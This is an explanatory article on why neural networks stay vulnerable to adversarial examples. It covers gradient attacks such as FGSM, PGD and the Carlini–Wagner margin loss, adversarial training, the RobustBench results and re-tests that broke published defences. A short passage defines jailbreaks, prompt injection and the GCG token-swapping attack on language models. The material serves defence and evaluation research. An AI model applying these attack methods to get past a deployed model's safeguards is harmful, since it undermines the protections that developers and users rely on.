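# Why neural networks remain hard to defend against adversarial attacks

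## Attacks as constrained optimisation: the basic ideas

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that makes a machine-learning model fail. The textbook target is an image classifier, a neural network that labels pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". An attacker changes a picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The term now covers any input chosen to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output, including text typed into a chatbot. Such inputs have proved very hard to defend against. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted that few published ones had survived attackers who knew how the defences worked.

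Work on adversarial attacks began with spam filters. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, dispute the common belief that the subject began in 2014 with image networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assigned a penalty to each change a spammer could make to an email and worked out which changes would get it past the filter with the lowest total penalty. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online in this form in 2017, attacked small neural networks and other classifiers that screened PDF files for malware. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name "adversarial examples". They found such examples for every image network they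 tried, and many of the images that fooled one network also fooled others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for these examples and an attack that needs only one step.

### Loss, gradient and budget

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. We write x for this list, y for the correct label and f for the network.

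The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how quickly the loss changes as one number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

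The attacker therefore looks for a change δ that solves

max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

where S contains the changes that the rules permit. The inputs x + δ that result make up the constraint set. Without some such limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a truck. The defender chooses the weights θ, and has to choose them before the attacker moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two problems as one:

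min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the defence. Adversarial training tries to solve this problem directly by training a network on attacks computed against it as it learns. A low enough average for the inner maximum would guarantee that few attacks succeed. When the network picks a wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the average of the inner maximum fell below 0.0069, attacks could therefore succeed on fewer than 1% of inputs. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds a point with a high loss, but another point may have a higher one.

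Most work on images defines S with a norm, a measure of the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. The limit, written ε, is called the budget, and the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can move by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full budget gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.74.

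Some papers instead look for the smallest change that makes the attack succeed. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest δ, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that made the network output that label. This method gives a distance for each image, whereas an attack with a fixed budget gives the percentage of images on which it succeeds.

Researchers use these budgets partly for convenience. Carlini and colleagues concede that the budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a network that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. A network that withstands attacks within the budget may still fail against such an attacker. A malware author, for example, does not need to keep changes small, only to keep the program working. In the PDF study by Biggio and colleagues, the classifier counted keywords. The constraints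 were that the attacker could add only a limited number of keywords and could not remove any, because deletions tend to corrupt the file.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, shows why small changes to an image can have large effects. It multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score s = w·x + b, and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. A change δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, whatever the original image was.

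An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every colour value that has a positive weight by the full 8 levels and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes that no value is within 8 levels of the limit it is moving towards.) Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 4.8.

If a coin flip decides the direction of the push on each value, the pushes mostly cancel. The sum of n independent pushes of size a, with random signs, has a standard deviation of a√n, which here is about 0.09. The worst case is larger than the typical case by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, although no pixel moves any further. If the usual logistic curve converts the score to a probability, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in "cat". Random signs typically change that confidence by no more than about one percentage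 point, while the attack lowers it to 6%. Repeating the random test many times would not help, because by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that random signs reach even half of the worst-case shift is below one in 10^166.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by up to a quarter of their range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but the digits stayed legible because the images are nearly pure black and white. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51%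 of the answers correct, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large made every answer wrong.

It is less clear whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers favour almost linear components, which make networks easier to train. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by tracing exactly which pieces a straight line from an image passes through. The image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. The strict version of the explanation is therefore wrong, but the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it works well.

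### From one step to many

The derivation is short. Close to x, the loss is approximately L + g·δ, where g is its gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the linear problem again with g in the place of w. Each pixel contributes its own slope times its own change, so the best choice under an ℓ∞ budget is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

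The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient g predicts will increase the loss. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step would instead run along g itself. The fast gradient sign method takes about as much computation as one step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

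For a linear classifier this single step is the best possible attack. For a deep network it is a guess, because the slopes at x may have changed by the time the pixels have moved 8 levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes them along the way:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.
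4. Return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep all pixels in the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step; if time allows, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

For example, a colour value that was 100 in the original might be allowed to end anywhere from 92 to 108, moving 2 levels per step. A random start puts it at 105. While the slope is positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes in the other pixels have meanwhile turned the slope negative, the next step lowers it to 106. The one-step attack would have moved it straight to 92 or 108 and stopped. Biggio and colleagues had already used this loop of stepping and projecting to lower a malware score.

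Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps matter by attacking one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of images correctly with no attack (its clean accuracy), 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Papers report robust accuracy as the share of correct answers under the strongest attack anyone has tried, so a stronger attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for five test images, and it kept reaching similar losses. This gave them some reason to think that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients, though they added that it did not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

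### Threat models and other terms

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and constraint set. The goal may be to cause any wrong label, a particular wrong label, or a kind of error that benefits the attacker, such as classifying a malicious file as harmless. The main distinction in knowledge and access is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs.

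Attackers can be effective even with only black-box access to a model. In an experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker had just 100 files of its own. It sent these to the target classifier, recorded the outputs, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real target almost as often as files built with full knowledge of it.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a credible threat model must at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send it queries. It also argues that a defence that takes ten seconds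 to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Threat models also constrain attackers. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack whose changes exceed that norm may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defence. A static attack set, by contrast, is a fixed list of known attacks that testers reuse unchanged on every new defence. The difference matters because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to a coarse grid before the network receives it. Tiny changes then usually have no effect, so the gradients are zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. An attacker who knows about the rounding can attack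 a copy of the network without the rounding, or estimate the gradients from queries.

The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or targets on which an attack reaches its goal, and the two rates can differ greatly. An attack that works one time in ten, independently on each attempt, succeeds against 88% of targets if the attacker is allowed twenty attempts per target.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Developers defend against these attacks with guard classifiers, which block harmful inputs or outputs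 and are either separate models or small classifiers on the model's internal activations. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail before real attackers do.

The same optimisation problem applies to text, where the constraint set contains strings of tokens, but an attacker cannot change a token by a small amount such as 3%. Biggio and colleagues had already faced this problem with inputs that change only in whole steps. They suggested moving to the valid neighbour of the current input whose change best aligns with the gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box attack on language models, similarly swaps one token at a time, using gradients as a guide.

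### What an attack or a proof can establish

A network is robust at an image x if f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S. A single counterexample disproves this, so the defender's task is much harder than the attacker's. If each of the 3,072 colour values can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, which gives about 10^3,780 permitted images around a single original. A PGD attack with 20 steps and 20 restarts tries about 400 of them.

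A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input under that constraint set. Anyone can run the model on the altered input and see the wrong label. They must also check that the alteration satisfies the constraints. For a norm constraint, they can subtract the original input from the altered one and measure the difference, but a constraint such as "the text must keep its meaning" requires judgement.

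An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search for one was poor. The experiments on PDF malware contain an early example of a poor search. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the older classifiers tested alongside them, most of which the attack evaded by adding a handful of keywords. But the networks' scores were flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that drew each malicious file towards the features of known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction, and many more of the files evaded the same networks.

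Sometimes the cause is the attack's code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that public software libraries often contain re-implementations of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some are faulty or weaker than the original. These flaws make the model under test look more robust. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, a study of paraphrases that fool text classifiers, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) conclude that a successful search is evidence of weakness by itself, while a failed search is informative only with a description of how it was done.

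Random testing is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. They call robustness "a negative goal" because it requires that no attack works. Failed attacks still justify some confidence in a defence when skilled people designed them specifically for it, with full access and plenty of time. For most defences, this is the only reason for confidence available.

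Only a proof that covers the whole constraint set can establish robustness, and robustness proved this way is called certified robustness. For the linear classifier above, the proof takes one line. No permitted change moves its score by more than about 4.8, so an image with a score of 5 is safe from all 10^3,780 variants. For deep networks, exact verification was already out of reach at modest sizes when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, and practical verifiers compute a cautious bound instead. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that a loose bound fails to certify some robust images, so a failed proof does not show that an image is vulnerable. *GF-Score* (2026) notes that most certificates apply only to individual inputs, so they have to be combined to describe a whole model.

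Attacks therefore give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If the best attack leaves 45.8% of test images correctly classified and a verifier can certify 30% of the test images, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 45.8%. Much of the disagreement over particular defences concerns gaps like this.

Several kinds of evidence bear on why defences keep failing, and they deserve different degrees of trust. Benchmarks run the same attacks on many networks at one fixed budget. This allows fair comparison, but each score is an upper limit on robustness that a better attack may lower. Re-tests, in which outside researchers write adaptive attacks on published defences, give the strongest evidence against individual defences. They cannot prove that the next defence will fail, though a long run of failures is a good reason to discount authors' own tests. A theorem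 can rule out whole classes of defence at once if the data or models meet its assumptions, but real data or models may not meet them. Guarantees prove that a defence works, but only against attacks within the constraint set in the proof.

Proofs are scarce for language models, and most of the evidence consists of attack success rates. Each rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since a better search could raise it. Experiments that test the same model against people, automated methods and AI agents give an idea of how much a single method may underestimate that vulnerability. Deployed systems face real attackers working under real constraints, but the operators see most of the attempts and publish few of them, and no count includes break-ins that nobody noticed.

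## Benchmark results: what adversarial training has achieved on images

Adversarial training is the defence for image classifiers that has best survived later attacks. Most of the evidence for its strength comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images showing ten kinds of object, such as horses, ships and trucks. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly, but that falls to zero when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Adversarially trained networks classified about 44% correctly under such attacks in 2017 and about 75% in 2024. The best score has hardly changed since, although people can recognise most of the attacked images that fooled one of the best networks.

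### Training on attacks

Mądry and colleagues turned the min-max problem into a training loop, with PGD as the attack. In the version that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran on CIFAR-10, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255, using the network's current weights and a budget of 8/255.
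3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, because the old attacks were aimed at weights that no longer exist.

The attack greatly increases the computation needed for adversarial training. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so ten steps take about as much computation as 20 forward passes. With the remaining work, a round of training takes the equivalent of about 27 forward passes, compared with 3 in ordinary training.

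Training on one-step attacks instead of ten-step attacks would save most of that computation, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained on one-step attacks kept 61.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 its robust accuracy was zero, even though its clean accuracy was 84.9%. The network had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Adding random noise before the single step brought robust accuracy at 8/255 back to 41.7%, so training with less computation is possible but needs care.

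Mądry and colleagues found that a network has to be much larger to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, because the boundary between the classes has to be more complicated.

Many later networks use a different loss called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has two terms:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term penalises any change in the network's answer under attack, even if the original answer was wrong. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 5.

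### Why more images help

Robustness carries over to new images much less well than ordinary accuracy does. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, attacked a leading network on both its training images and the test images. Without an attack, the network scored 99.2% on the training images and 93.3% on the test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under attack, it still scored 93.4% on the training images but only 73.9% on the test images, a gap of almost 20 points.

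As expected, training on more images narrows such a gap. A 2020 version of the public leaderboard RobustBench lists two networks of the same design from the same research group. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 57.1% robust accuracy, and the one trained with additional images had 65.9%.

Suitable extra photographs are scarce, so researchers began generating synthetic images with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. By 2023 some training sets contained 50 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different ones, along with the real images. They also trained a network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7%, slightly above the previous record. The diffusion models had themselves been trained on CIFAR-10, so the synthetic images are mostly variations on the images in that dataset.

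### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Comparing defences was difficult while every research group chose its own attack. The usual answer since 2020 has been AutoAttack, a suite by Croce and Hein. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every network, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, and when the loss stops rising it halves them and returns to the best point so far.
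- The second is the same search with a different loss. A very confident network has a cross-entropy gradient close to zero, which can stall the first attack. The replacement loss compares the scores of the leading labels as a ratio, so inflating all the scores does not change it.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, then checks whether that change is within the budget.
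- Square Attack is a black-box method. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all networks without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The study used weaker attacks instead, because AutoAttack's results were too uniformly low to distinguish these networks from one another.

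The choice of attack can change how defended networks rank. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added several published modules to one small adversarially trained network. Their own module raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. An older module, CIFS, raised accuracy by 2 points under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

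The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Its maintainers restrict which defences they admit, to exclude those that only disable gradients. The *RobustBench* paper also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, in case designers start to fit their defences to AutoAttack.

### From 44% to 75%

The table follows the CIFAR-10 scores at a budget of 8/255.

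| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget 7.9/255) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from better diffusion models | 93.3% | 70.7% |
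| 2023 | Modified network design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |

These rows do not isolate the effect of each idea. For example, TRADES beat the 2017 network by 9 points with the same architecture, but in 2020 plain adversarial training reached 53.4% on a somewhat larger network when training stopped before the network overfitted. Still, the overall rise is real progress under a fixed and fairly strong test, and clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy.

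The last gain in the table is less certain than the one before it. Amini and colleagues modified the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues without training it further. When a value passing between layers is close to its usual average, the modified network replaces it with that average, on the theory that small variations there carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

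It also makes the gradient zero wherever the replacement happens, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain could be gradient masking. They tested a small network with an adaptive attack that avoided the blocked values, and its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.6% without the change. The change also improved accuracy against Square Attack. These results suggest that part of the gain is real, but Amini and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on the record network.

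In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result at this budget, and the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, with 91.9% clean accuracy. Its model starts from the same network by Bartoldson and colleagues and replaces the last stage with one that compares each image's features with class averages, which depend partly on the other images in the batch. The paper states that this design obfuscates gradients, and it uses its own combination of attacks rather than the full AutoAttack suite. The original network scored 74.1% under that combination, so the improvement is 2.3 points, though these scores are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard's.

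The standstill may be partly due to the expense of training large networks. Much current work, including that of Gonçalves and colleagues, tests new ideas on small networks that score below 50%, and it is unclear how many of those ideas would still help the highest-scoring networks.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the problem was simply a lack of scale. They trained WideResNets, a standard type of image network, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights). The training sets held 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They measured the quality of these images by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and would be 0 for a perfect match. Their seven sources of images had FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54.

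They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, while E′ stays constant. For perfect synthetic images, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B′ = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E′ = 0.48. Imperfect images multiply E′ by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ by (1 + FID)^−0.28, so poorer images raise the minimum loss and make additional data less useful. A second fit converts loss to accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

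Their best network, for example, had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images (counting repeats) with an FID of about 1.7. The three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. Their sum, 0.70, corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack.

Most of that loss comes from the term that does not shrink with scale. By the same formula, an unlimited network trained on unlimited images from the best available generator would reach about 84%. Perfect images would raise the limit to about 90%. Progress toward either limit is slow, because halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and so about 370 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10^21 arithmetic operations to train their record network. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30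 even with perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

The law was useful at ordinary scales. It implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat it by about a point.

The predicted ceiling is less certain than the formula's fit to the data, because it relies on extrapolating across nearly nine orders of magnitude of computation and to synthetic images of a quality that nobody has produced. An alternative formula in the same study put the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would mean a limit near 87%. Both formulas also describe only one family of networks, trained in one way on one dataset. A better training method would have different constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that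 progress depends on finding such a method.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A limit below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, so the same team examined the images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, marking each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked versions.

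Assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption. These figures do not measure how robust people are, because the attacks were aimed at the network. The three people also mislabelled some of the original images, which are tiny and sometimes unclear, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

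Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to decide which images the attack had spoiled. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

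The benchmark marks every answer against the original label, on the assumption that no permitted change can alter what the picture shows. At 8/255, that assumption fails for some images. A network that answered exactly as people do would be marked wrong on those images, so 100% is the wrong target. The problem may grow as defences improve, because earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

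Invalid images do not explain most of the failures, however. Removing them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points on images that still match their labels. These figures rely on three labellers from the team that built the network. A larger study could change them by a few points, but hardly enough to close the gap.

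### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The models fall into four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a budget. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

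| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points lost, all matches | Points lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

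The last two columns show how much clean accuracy the models lose on average compared with an ordinary network. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same architecture and used one for a related architecture instead. The final column excludes those models and is the better guide, though it covers only ten models on CIFAR-100.

A loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 means about three times as many mistakes on unattacked images, because the typical ordinary network in the comparison is 96% accurate. The best robust networks do better than this average. The 75.28% model has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

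Even these figures may understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracies for ordinary networks come from published papers and model collections with differing training recipes, and many of those networks were trained without the millions of extra images used for the leading robust ones. Bunzel proposes evaluating both kinds of network under a single protocol, and training ordinary versions of the architectures that have no published figure.

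Robust accuracy is also higher on CIFAR-10 than on the other ℓ∞ tracks. The best result is 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is only half as large.

Theorists disagree about how much of this loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, but current training methods seem to lose some accuracy without gaining robustness. They usually attack every training image with the same budget. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the attacks on images so close to a class boundary that a tenth of that budget was enough to change the network's answer. This improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, whereas weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

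### Larger budgets and other norms

A network's protection does not drop abruptly at the perturbation budget it was trained against. Amini and colleagues used the PGD variants from AutoAttack to attack two small networks of the same design, one trained normally and one adversarially trained at 8/255.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
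| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 12.0% |

Changing each colour value by at most one level halves the accuracy of the ordinary network but barely affects the adversarially trained one. But its robustness falls steadily as larger changes are allowed, and little remains at twice the limit used in training.

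Changing the norm exposes the network to images that its training never covered. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one colour value by half its full range, about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ budget permits, or some 250 values by 8 levels each. The ℓ∞ budget lets all 3,072 values move by 8 levels, so each budget permits images that the other forbids. When Amini and colleagues attacked their ℓ∞-trained network under this ℓ2 budget, it kept 60.0% accuracy. A network of similar size on the ℓ2 leaderboard, trained for that norm, scored 67.7%. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore gives some protection against ℓ2 attacks, but less than training against ℓ2 attacks directly.

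Leading networks have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacked ten models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, the last of which adds up the sizes of all the changes. It concludes that testing with a single norm hides some of the worst failures. So a score of 75.28% applies only to changes of at most 8 levels per colour value, and it does not show how a network would score on a rotated picture, a sticker on a road sign or larger changes.

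Even for a fixed constraint set, the score also depends on which attacks are used to measure it. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence can withstand all of them without being robust. Adversarially trained networks have mostly kept their scores when researchers tried stronger attacks, but other kinds of defence have not. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced one CIFAR-10 defence's score from 62% to 11% with attacks written specifically for it.

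## Re-testing published image defences: how they were broken

Outside researchers who re-test published defences usually find that the reported robust accuracy was much too high. They design an attack for the defended network and measure its robust accuracy again. They keep the original paper's dataset and constraint set, so any fall in accuracy comes from the better attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) documented how they broke thirteen defences, including their failed attempts. They read each paper for signs that its attacks were too weak, studied the code, and wrote down guesses about what might break the defence. Then they tried the simplest attack that would test a guess, and added complications only when it failed. They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and the twelve teams that replied all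 agreed that the attacks worked.

### Defensive distillation and the margin loss

An early target was defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. During training, defensive distillation divides the logits by a "temperature" of 100. It trains one network this way, then trains a second network of the same design using the first network's probabilities as labels. After training, the second network runs without the division.

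In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel, two of the designers of defensive distillation, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner broke it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They got the defended network to output a wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

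Distillation had only made the gradient vanish. The second network learned logits about 100 times larger than usual so that it could give confident answers despite the division in training. Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct label 2 points above the only other label, which gives the other label a probability of 12%. If the gap is 200 points, that probability falls to about 10^−87. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to this probability. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below 10^−45, so the computer records a gradient of zero and the attack never changes the image.

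Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by computing the loss from the logits. Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ )

where Z_i is the logit of class i. The part after c is a margin loss. It measures how far the target label trails the best other label, and its slope stays useful however confident the network is. The number κ sets how large a lead the target label should gain, and zero is enough for a bare success. The number c balances success against distance, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. To keep every pixel valid, the attack writes it as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts w.

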